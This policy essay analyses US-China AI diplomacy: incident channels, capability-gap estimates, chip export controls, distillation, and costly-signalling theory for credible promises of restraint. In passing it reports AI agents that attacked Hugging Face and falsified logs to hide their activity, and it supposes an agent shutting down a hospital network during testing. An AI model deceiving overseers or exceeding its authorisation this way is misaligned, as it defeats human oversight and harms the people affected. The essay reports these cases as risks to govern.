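On the same day as Bessent's interview, Trump announced something wider, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details about their content or when the two governments would negotiate them. A day earlier he had spoken of safeguards "at least on a minimal basis". When a reporter asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

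At the APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. That could be consistent with a bilateral bargain if he objects only to global rules, but it leaves little room for guardrails that would slow American companies down.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their most urgent business there will be tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

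### Talks and chip controls in the same week

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which leads the American side in the AI talks, was therefore also helping to restrict China's AI. Bessent sees no contradiction, because he considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official who already suspected the United States of trying to contain China would see the timing as proof.

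China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Beijing needed to stop a spiral of export controls and saw Trump as its best option. If so, China may be taking part in the AI talks partly to protect its supply of chips, which would make its attendance weaker evidence that it fears losing control of AI.

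Having the same officials handle trade and AI both helps and harms the talks. Bessent and He meet often, so they have many chances to discuss AI, and each can reach his president quickly. But a dispute over chips or rare minerals could interrupt their work on incidents just when relations are at their worst. Sheehan's advice to keep chip exports out of safety talks would also be hard to follow.

### What the incident channel lacks

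The channel for AI incidents is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed to build. In mid-November, people briefed on the summit preparations told Reuters that it was not yet working and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The governments still have to settle how they would handle, for example, an AI agent that breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down while an American company is testing it.

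1. The company has to notice. That may take time, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified logs to hide their activity.
2. The company has to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California and New York have passed such laws, but their reports go to state authorities.
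3. An official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The two governments have not published a threshold.
4. The official has to know whom to call. Neither government has named the body responsible, and Triolo expects that each will need dedicated technical staff.
5. The Chinese official who answers has to believe that nobody in the United States ordered the attack.

Experts disagree about what should trigger a call. Triolo would expect one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. A low threshold would produce many calls about minor break-ins, and companies would resist reporting them all. A high threshold might delay the first call until after serious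 harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would also count.

The last step may be the hardest. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, but the two could look identical on the victim's network. A government that had launched an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. To be believed, the American official might have to hand over the agent's instructions and records of what it did, which could reveal how the company's model works. The Chinese side might have to describe the damage, and so expose weaknesses in its networks. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information.

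Even a poor channel could be useful. If a Chinese official hears from an American counterpart before the hospital's staff find the cause, he has at least one explanation other than an attack. Repeated calls would also let each side check the other's earlier claims against what later came out. But such a channel deals with accidents after they happen, and would not stop a company from training the next, more capable agent.

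### Why nothing yet limits development

Nothing either government has promised so far prevents its companies from training the largest models they can afford. Keeping people in charge of military decisions does not limit how capable the AI advising them can become. Exchanging test methods would be a step towards a limit, because the two countries cannot enforce a cap on capability until they agree how to measure it. But neither government has promised to hold back a model that fails a test.

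Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He sees China as behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. These views suggest that the two governments can discuss AI because Washington feels secure, but do not limit it because Washington will not give up its lead and Beijing still hopes to take it.

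The talks could still lead to broader agreements, because officials who have handled a few small incidents together would be better prepared to negotiate over larger issues. The clearest sign of a change would be an agreement on a limit on AI capability or computing power, and on who would verify compliance.

### Conversations between scientists

Unofficial meetings have dealt more directly with what AI developers should not build. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, seek power without authorisation, help design weapons of mass destruction, or deceive their makers.

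The Tsinghua centre has held a separate dialogue with Brookings on AI and national security since 2019. The centre's founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister, so she understands what officials might accept and can speak more freely than they do. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, she said worsening relations between China and the United States were harming joint work on AI's risks. Her complaint is close to the government's position, but she treats the risks as a reason to cooperate despite the rivalry.

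These groups can draft wording for governments to use later, and they let each side learn which dangers the other takes seriously, but they cannot promise that a company or a state will stop. Their red lines are also open to interpretation. The one on self-improvement prohibits an AI from helping to build its successor only if people have not approved and assisted the work, so a company could automate most of its research and still claim to comply.

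## How close the race is and what each state's conduct shows

Four questions divide the people who argue about mutual restraint:

- Would the two states rather have a stable balance than a chance of leapfrogging each other?
- Can either believe the other's promise to hold back?
- Could either find out if the other cheated?
- Does openness about the pace of development reassure a rival or alarm it?

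Nobody can observe what a government prefers, so the evidence on stability and leapfrogging is indirect. It comes from the gap between the two countries in AI, which affects what each could gain by racing, and from what each has done so far.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models as they appear, and CAISI (2026) covers DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results on hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, relies on people's votes.

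| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 data | Best US and Chinese models, by users' votes | 2.7 percent |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best US and Chinese models, by Epoch's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, by Epoch's index | 4 months on average since January |
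| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |

Open-weight models can be downloaded and run by anyone. The leading ones are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed. The gap between open and closed models can therefore differ from the gap between the two countries, though people often treat them as the same. In Stanford's ranking, the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, scores above every open-weight model.

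### What 2.7 percent means

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed had 1,464. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

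The US lead used to be far larger. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. At that difference, GPT-4 would win roughly 85 percent of votes. By February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind the leading US model, though the gap has since widened a little.

The percentage means very little, because it is 39 points divided by 1,464 on a chess-style scale whose zero is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, no vote would change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. Voters may also be unable to tell which of two models is better at a task they couldn't do themselves. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that companies can tune their models specifically to do well on Arena. Qi's September article in the Global Times nevertheless quoted the 2.7 percent as proof that American anxiety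 about China was well founded.

### Why the estimates in months differ

CAISI's method borrows from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from their results on 16 sets of tests. On CAISI's scale, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 points of added ability multiply its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The eight-month lag is measured from GPT-5, an earlier American model about as good as V4 Pro.

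DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics competition problems, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5. It scored 44 percent against 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, and 32 percent against 71 on hacking challenges. Companies can train, deliberately or by accident, on published tests but not on tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

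GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, fits the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between two of Anthropic's latest models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and about six months behind the American frontier overall. CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and on GLM-5.2 the British institute's shorter hacking tasks showed the same four-month lag as CAISI's. Both facts make bias less likely, though an American agency might want to show that America is ahead.

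Analysts also define a lag in different ways. One is to count the months since the leader passed the laggard's current score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Another is to estimate how long the laggard would take to reach the leader's current score. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored almost 8 points higher, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, as estimated by Epoch AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 attributes the difficulty to progress coming in jumps, because companies release models every few weeks or months. An analyst can compare the laggard with the next model above it or below it, or fit smooth lines to both countries' results, and each choice gives a different number.

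The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from about 148 to 159, which is more than nine months of progress at the frontier's usual speed. A change in the gap from five months to four is therefore well within the uncertainty in a single model's score.

### What a few months can hide

The British institute found a gap of four months on separate hacking skills and nearly seven months on a simulated attack against a whole company network. A model that is good at individual steps may still be unable to plan and carry out a long attack.

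UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, while they reached between steps 28 and 29. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that let the attacker run any program on the target machine, while Kimi K3 turned none. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, poorly defended company.

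The same lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress is fast. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated in June that GLM-5.2 matched an American model only 3.4 months older. But by then the best American model scored 60 on the index he used, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. A government worried about military surprise should care about the size of that gap as well as when its rival will reach its current level.

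Tests of released models also miss the models that companies hold back. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, and Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released. The British institute warns that its estimate does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

This evidence reasonably supports a gap of half a year or slightly more. Tests that companies cannot prepare for mostly put it at four to eight months, and they deserve more weight than votes or the companies' own results. The gap shows no clear trend over the past year. On hacking, the British institute's estimate fell from between 6 and 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 in July 2026, but in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7. Stanford HAI says American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded places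 at the top since early 2025, while Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. They differ on what counts as the top, since voters may briefly favour a model that isn't the most capable.

### Money and chips

The gap in resources is much wider than the gap in models. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* reports Stanford's finding that private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because they leave out investment by Chinese state funds.

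Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and they struggle to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic also cites an estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic campaigns for such controls, which is a reason for some caution about its choice of studies, but none of the evidence here suggests that China is close to parity in chips.

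China filed 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents, according to The Next Web (2026), and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Patent counts are a poor measure of quality, since American patents receive more than half of the citations from later patents. The robots matter more for the rivalry, because a country that already automates its factories can put a slightly weaker AI model to work sooner.

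### Export controls

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them over the next two years. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay critical of the policy, Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, but the Trump administration blocked that chip too in April 2025. A month later the administration withdrew a Biden rule that would have controlled where AI chips could go worldwide.

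The United States has since both loosened and tightened its chip controls. It approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but Beijing then effectively blocked its import. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Before the rule, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on controlled American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. Others smuggled chips directly into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

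The Cairo Review argues that the controls have largely failed, because DeepSeek built strong models despite them, and puts the cost to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that Chinese executives say the shortage of chips is holding them back. Both could be right, since a policy can slow a rival without stopping it. Chinese companies have much less money and compute than the leaders but stay within a year of them. This is partly because they have excellent researchers and have found ways to train models cheaply, but they also use smuggled and rented chips and copy American models. If the rented chips matter most, the gap should widen during 2027 as the new rule takes effect. If the gap stays the same, that would be good evidence that the controls delay China less than their supporters think.

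### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. A former ByteDance researcher has said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own training data. The White House science office published a memo on distillation in the spring of 2026, and the US government followed it with an advisory in September. China denied the accusation, and the Global Times was still calling the distillation "alleged" in September.

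The evidence that some laboratories distil American models is fairly strong, but it does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from copying. One possible clue is Kimi K3's weakness at hacking, which The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested might result from distillation. This is plausible because American companies try to block requests for help with serious attacks, and a model trained on another's answers learns little about subjects the other refuses to discuss. But Moonshot might have put less effort into the model's hacking ability.

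Distillation complicates mutual restraint. A country that copies the leader's models depends on the leader's continued progress, so it has less to gain from leapfrogging than its closeness suggests. But American officials see copying as proof that China will break rules to catch up, which makes them less willing to believe its promises.

### What the United States seems to want

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, is openly competitive. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI. Later statements are similar. In September 2026, when companies were debating a slowdown, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China if it adopted a moratorium, as Qi reports.

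The chip sales fit this picture less well. A government that thought a decisive strategic advantage was a year or two away, and put it above all else, would be unlikely to sell its rival the most important input. Approving the H200 suggests that Washington also cares about Nvidia's revenue, or wants China to stay dependent on American chips. Either motive is more typical of a long commercial rivalry than of a sprint for superintelligence. The November rule is more consistent with a sprint, and together the two policies suggest that the administration has no settled view of what it is racing for.

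American companies are less ambiguous, and several say openly that they intend to build superintelligence. A Chinese official could reasonably give those statements more weight than any government plan, since the companies decide what to train.

### What China seems to want

China's main national AI programme is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. Its best-known targets are for use, with penetration of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected a single system to decide the contest would be more likely to set a target for capability. Anthropic, which is critical of Beijing, also describes AI Plus as a programme to spread AI through the economy and the state, with special attention to robots.

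Beijing's refusal of the H200 is more telling, because it denied Chinese companies better chips to help the domestic industry. That makes sense for a government planning for the 2030s, but much less for one that believes superintelligence is two years away and wants it first. The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks, since companies could rent similar chips abroad. That route is now restricted, so Beijing's next decision will be stronger evidence of its priorities. If it lets H200s in, it may have decided that speed matters more than self-sufficiency.

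China's open-weight releases also suggest an interest in wide adoption, since a state seeking a secret lead would not let its companies give their best models to everyone, including the Pentagon. However, Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their strongest models closed. They may be doing so to make money, because it is hard to charge for a model that is also available for free. Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. A state order to stop releasing models would be much stronger evidence that China is seeking a secret lead than a company's own decision to sell them.

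The laboratories are more ambitious than the national plan. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long spoken of building AGI. The leadership could come to share these aims. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance at Cambridge, has argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence goes well beyond the evidence of China's aims. The public record supports him so far, though it would look much the same if the leadership had recently changed its mind privately.

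American advances might cause such a change. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his country to someone still sharpening swords while the other side sets up a machine gun. China's military use of AI is also less reassuring than its civilian programme. The Cairo Review describes China's leading AI companies as civilian, with few or no military links, while Anthropic says the Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Both claims can be true, because an army can download an open-weight model without its maker's help. The companies' civilian status is therefore weak evidence of how the state will use their work.

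### Whether a narrow gap helps restraint

One could argue that a close race favours restraint because neither side can count on winning. Suppose, as in the earlier tables, that winning is worth 5 and losing 0, and that racing lowers each side's payoff by 0.5, win or lose. If each state has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 2 to each. If the United States has an 80 percent chance, the race is worth 3.5 to it and 0.5 to China. Joint restraint is worth 4 to each, so it would then improve the American position by only 0.5, and an agreement would fail if sharing research or accepting intrusive inspections set Washington back by more than that. In a level race, restraint improves each side's position by 2, so both could accept considerably more burdensome terms.

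A narrow gap also makes cheating more rewarding. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies secretly continued at their usual speed, the Chinese companies would catch up in four months at the smallest gap Epoch has measured since 2023, and in 14 months at the largest. Both times would probably be longer without American models to copy. A wide lead gives the leader time to discover the deception and respond. A narrow gap therefore gives both states more reason to want an agreement, but also makes a breach harder to recover from.

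Anthropic expects the breach to matter more, and thinks prospects for working with China on safety are best when the United States has a large lead. The historical record is weak evidence either way. The two governments held no talks devoted to AI in 2023, when the American lead was widest, and have held several since it shrank. But AI also became far more capable in those years, which gave them more to discuss. There has also been no period with both a narrow gap and reliable inspections, the conditions under which a close race would be most likely to help.

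Each government's beliefs about the gap may matter more than its true size, and the published figures vary enough for each to choose one that suits it. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Department from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, puts Chinese models as little as three to six months behind. A White House that wants to refuse a deal can cite CAISI's estimate of eight months as a lead worth keeping, and Chinese planners can read Stanford's 2.7 percent gap as a sign that they will soon lead. If both governments expect to win, both will refuse a deal that leaves them level, even if a neutral observer would call the race even.

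### Ambition or fear

Racing is poor evidence that a state wants to dominate, because a state that fears falling behind also races. Suppose an American official thinks China is equally likely to have either motive. He also expects 95 percent of governments that want dominance to spend heavily on chips and models, along with 90 percent of those that fear falling behind. Seeing China spend heavily should then raise his estimate that it wants dominance from 50 percent to about 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but almost any realistic ones give a similar result. The same reasoning applies to a Chinese official who studies American export controls.

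People on each side nevertheless interpret the other's conduct as ambition. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher whom Qi interviewed, said that Americans assume other countries would do to them what Americans would do to others. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst in the same article, made a similar assumption about American companies. He predicted that none would really slow down, since each wants the others to slow while it continues.

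Amodei's case shows that someone can fear a race and still join it. In 2017 he warned that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review quotes this warning and criticises him for having become a staunch advocate of winning by 2025. It argues that fear of a decisive advantage is producing the race, because each side's precautions confirm the other's suspicions. That fits the evidence on China, whose push for its own chips became much more urgent after the 2022 export controls. But it can't be the whole explanation because, as Anthropic notes, Beijing had launched major chip programmes years before the controls.

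A better test of a state's motives is how it acts when it has less to fear. In 2023, when American models were far ahead, American companies did not use the lead to slow down, and Washington kept tightening its export controls. That counts against the idea that the United States races only out of fear of China. Competition among the companies partly explains why they did not slow down, and few officials then thought AI was dangerous enough to need slowing. China has not faced the same test because it has not yet had a clear lead in AI models.

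## What makes a signal of restraint believable

A state that fears a race and a state that wants to win one will both build AI quickly, so a government that intends to hold back needs a way to show it. Promises alone are cheap talk, whereas a costly signal is an action whose cost either gives the rival evidence about the sender's intentions or changes what the sender will later want to do.

Scholars developed the idea to explain threats. After 1945 the United States had commitments around the world, and it needed other governments to believe that it would go to war to honor them. According to Reiter's *Introduction* (2025), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed in the 1950s that a state can make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands. In February 2026 Patell and Guest applied this work to the opposite problem of how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its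 rivals.

### Four ways to pay for a signal

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways of making a commitment costly. Leaders can tie their hands, so that their own public will punish them if they don't follow through, or sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these differ in when the state bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does next. Combining the two gives four types of cost.

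| | Payable whatever the state does later | Dependent on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Suppose the United States promises never to use AI to threaten China's survival. If the president makes the promise in public, he ties his hands, because the country's reputation will suffer only if he breaks it. Dismantling a new military data centre would be a sunk cost, since the government could not get the centre back whatever it did afterwards. A binding agreement to fund a joint research institute for ten years would be an installment cost. Depositing money abroad that the government could recover only by keeping the promise would be a reducible cost.

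Real signals often mix these types. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek's main example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive at first but would make a later war less harmful to the state that built it, so that state's threat to fight is more believable. President Kennedy's evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis had the same effect.

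Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults. He told them that one imaginary country had threatened another with war over territory, and he varied the type and size of the cost the threatening country had accepted. The participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely that country was to carry out its threat.

| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
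| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four types of cost, a low cost was no more convincing than none. People may take a small cost as a sign of weak commitment. Only reducible costs helped at both levels, perhaps because people expect a country to want its money back. The participants were ordinary Americans judging threats between countries they knew nothing about, so the results are only a rough guide to how Chinese officials would judge an American promise.

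### Why an up-front payment fails

A sunk cost can make a threat believable because the state that cares most about a territory will sacrifice the most to keep it. Patell and Guest show that this reasoning fails for promises of restraint, because the state that most wants its rival to leave it alone may be the one planning to dominate.

Suppose the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and China will attack first unless the United States reassures it. Avoiding the attack is worth 50 to any American government. Once it has the advantage, an aggressive government would gain a further 100 by exploiting it, while a restrained one would gain nothing. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Patell and Guest's.)

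| | Restrained government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Value of avoiding the attack | 50 | 50 |
| Value of exploiting dominance later | 0 | 100 |
| Most it would pay up front | 50 | 150 |

Suppose a restrained US government and an aggressive one would both spend 40 to reassure China, but only the aggressive one would spend 60. There is no amount that only the restrained government would spend, so the spending gives China no reason to think the government is restrained. Installment costs, which come due over time, fail for the same reason, because a government owes them whether or not it keeps its promise.

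A penalty deters an aggressive government from breaking its promise only if it exceeds what the government could gain by breaking it. Suppose the government could take 100 after gaining dominance. If the penalty is 80, it breaks the promise and still gains 20, but if the penalty is 120, it keeps the promise. The same threshold of 100 applies to a deposit that the government would forfeit.

Even a large enough penalty would not show China which kind of government it was dealing with, because both kinds would make the promise and keep it, but China would be safe either way. The penalty could reveal an aggressive government only if that government would rather fight now than hold an advantage it could not use, perhaps because it expected China to catch up. If leaving the advantage unused would cost it 60 and a war would cost it 50, it would refuse any penalty above 150, because war would then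 be better than either keeping the promise or breaking it. The refusal would show China that the government was aggressive, but it would also lead to war.

### When the promise comes due

A penalty must still be large enough to deter a state when it has the chance to break its promise, and by then AI may have made the state much richer or more powerful. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A fine equal to 5 percent of the American economy would be painful today, but it would be only half a percent of an economy ten times the size. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to deal with the state later, which matters much less if the state no longer needs them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary either, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

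Patell and Guest think a country would still risk some damage to its reputation. A country that could grow rich and admired through AI might not want to rule the world as a tyrant. But they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

Intentions can also change (the "type shift problem"). A new president may want different things, and an existing one may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held such power, so past behaviour is a poor guide to how one would use it.

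Suppose that China would lose 50 in a war and 200 if an American government exploited its dominance, and that no penalty deters such a government from doing so. China is certain that the present American government is restrained, but thinks there is a chance *p* that the government will have become aggressive by the time it gains dominance. China's expected loss is 200*p* if it waits and 50 if it attacks, so it waits only if *p* is at most 25 percent. If each presidential election had a 15 percent chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, and no such government gave up power, the risk after two elections would be about 28 percent, and China would have a reason to attack even though it fully trusted the present government.

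A penalty can keep a country restrained after a change of government, but only if the old government set it high enough. For example, a penalty of 120 would restrain leaders who valued dominance at 100, but not successors who valued it at 300.

### Whether slowing down is different

An aggressive government may lose more by slowing AI development than a restrained one would, because slowing down delays the dominance it wants. Burning money, by contrast, costs both the same amount. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains and tests a theory of reassurance that the political scientist Andrew Kydd built on this kind of difference. In Kydd's model, both kinds of state suffer equally if they cooperate and the other side cheats, but only a hostile state gains by cheating, so it always gives up more by cooperating. Kydd concludes that there must be some level of risk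 that a benign state would accept and a hostile one would not.

The earlier example can show when this works for AI. Suppose now that a government that keeps racing has a 50% chance of provoking an attack, and gains dominance if no attack comes. Slowing down prevents the attack but delays benefits, which lowers the government's payoff by 10.

- A restrained government gets minus 25 on average by racing and minus 10 by slowing, so it slows.
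- An aggressive government gets 25 on average by racing, which is half of 100 minus half of 50. Slowing gives it minus 10, plus 100 times the chance that it will still achieve dominance. It slows only if that chance is above 35 percent.

A slowdown would therefore distinguish the restrained government from the aggressive one only if it reduced the chance of dominance to less than 35 percent. An up-front payment still could not distinguish them, because the restrained government would now pay at most 25 and the aggressive one would pay up to 75, so it could match any payment the restrained one made.

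By this test, Beijing would learn little from Amodei's version of pacing. He wants democracies to stay ahead, so his plan would hardly reduce the chance of American dominance, and a government that wanted dominance could follow it. Such a government might even prefer the plan, since it would need AI it could control. China would find a slowdown far more convincing if it used up most of the American lead or came with looser chip controls, but for the same reason it would be far harder to defend in Washington.

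The fear of attack can also make a slowdown less informative. If racing were certain to provoke an attack, the aggressive government would get minus 50 by racing and at least minus 10 by slowing, so it would slow down regardless of its plans. The threats of sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja favour might therefore slow a rival without revealing anything about what it wants.

Sceptics of reassurance also argue that a hostile state will take any step small enough to be safe, hoping for a better opportunity later, while a step large enough to prove something may be too dangerous for a frightened state. In response, Kydd proposes starting with moderate stakes and raising them as trust grows. The less the two sides trust each other at first, the smaller the opening step should be.

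Yoder and Haynes tested this on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played thousands of two-round games for money. Some players had the payoffs of the trust dilemma and others had those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knew only the odds that the other was benign. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second round to twice as much. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60 percent of the players who cooperated were benign. At the highest, nearly 85 percent were, but many benign players were too afraid to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicted.

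Players did much worse than predicted when trust was low. If they knew that each had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even with moderate stakes in the first. Students playing for a dollar are a weak stand-in for heads of government, who can talk to each other and send inspectors. But the result is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, which start with very little trust. A moderate slowdown might fail as a signal because the other side discounts it, even if it is sound in theory.

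### Promises, rules and laws

Patell and Guest propose measures that the United States could begin now. They don't expect any single measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

Diplomacy is the easiest signal to send. Officials can say anything in private, but if they emphasise the same goals year after year, foreign governments may slowly come to believe them. Talks could draw attention to benefits that China would share, such as cures for diseases. They would also let Americans find out whether China believed their other signals. Americans might otherwise learn that it doubted them only when it attacked. Regular contact helps most when intentions may change, since each meeting gives new evidence of what the current government wants. Appointing officials with a record of caution about using force might also help, though foreigners may not know that record.

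The United States could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents developers write to describe how an AI system should behave. It has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter and, with China, in the Shanghai Communiqué. A model trained on such a specification would refuse to help attack another state's independence. The government could limit who may use versions of the model without this rule and require a public procedure for changing the rule.

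This would constrain the government only weakly. Users often get models to do what their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to drop a rule. Companies and governments want models to follow their specifications anyway, so research on how to achieve this is little evidence of restraint unless a public promise accompanies it.

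Other proposals concern secret weapons. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects through Special Access Programs, and the secretary of defense can waive the normal reporting rules so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about a project. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons developed with AI. The Pentagon could also declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression, and the official responsible for defense policy, who helps oversee the programs, could join the diplomacy.

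Congress could make a surprise attack harder by strengthening its control over war. The Constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have ordered limited strikes without its approval, including on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force would give opponents a chance to object, which would make ignoring them more politically damaging.

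The wording of a war powers law would matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might not meet that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. Covert operations are another loophole, because presidents can sometimes inform only eight congressional leaders, or explain themselves to the intelligence committees afterwards. Patell and Guest propose tightening those rules too. Congress has not passed any of the war powers bills they discuss.

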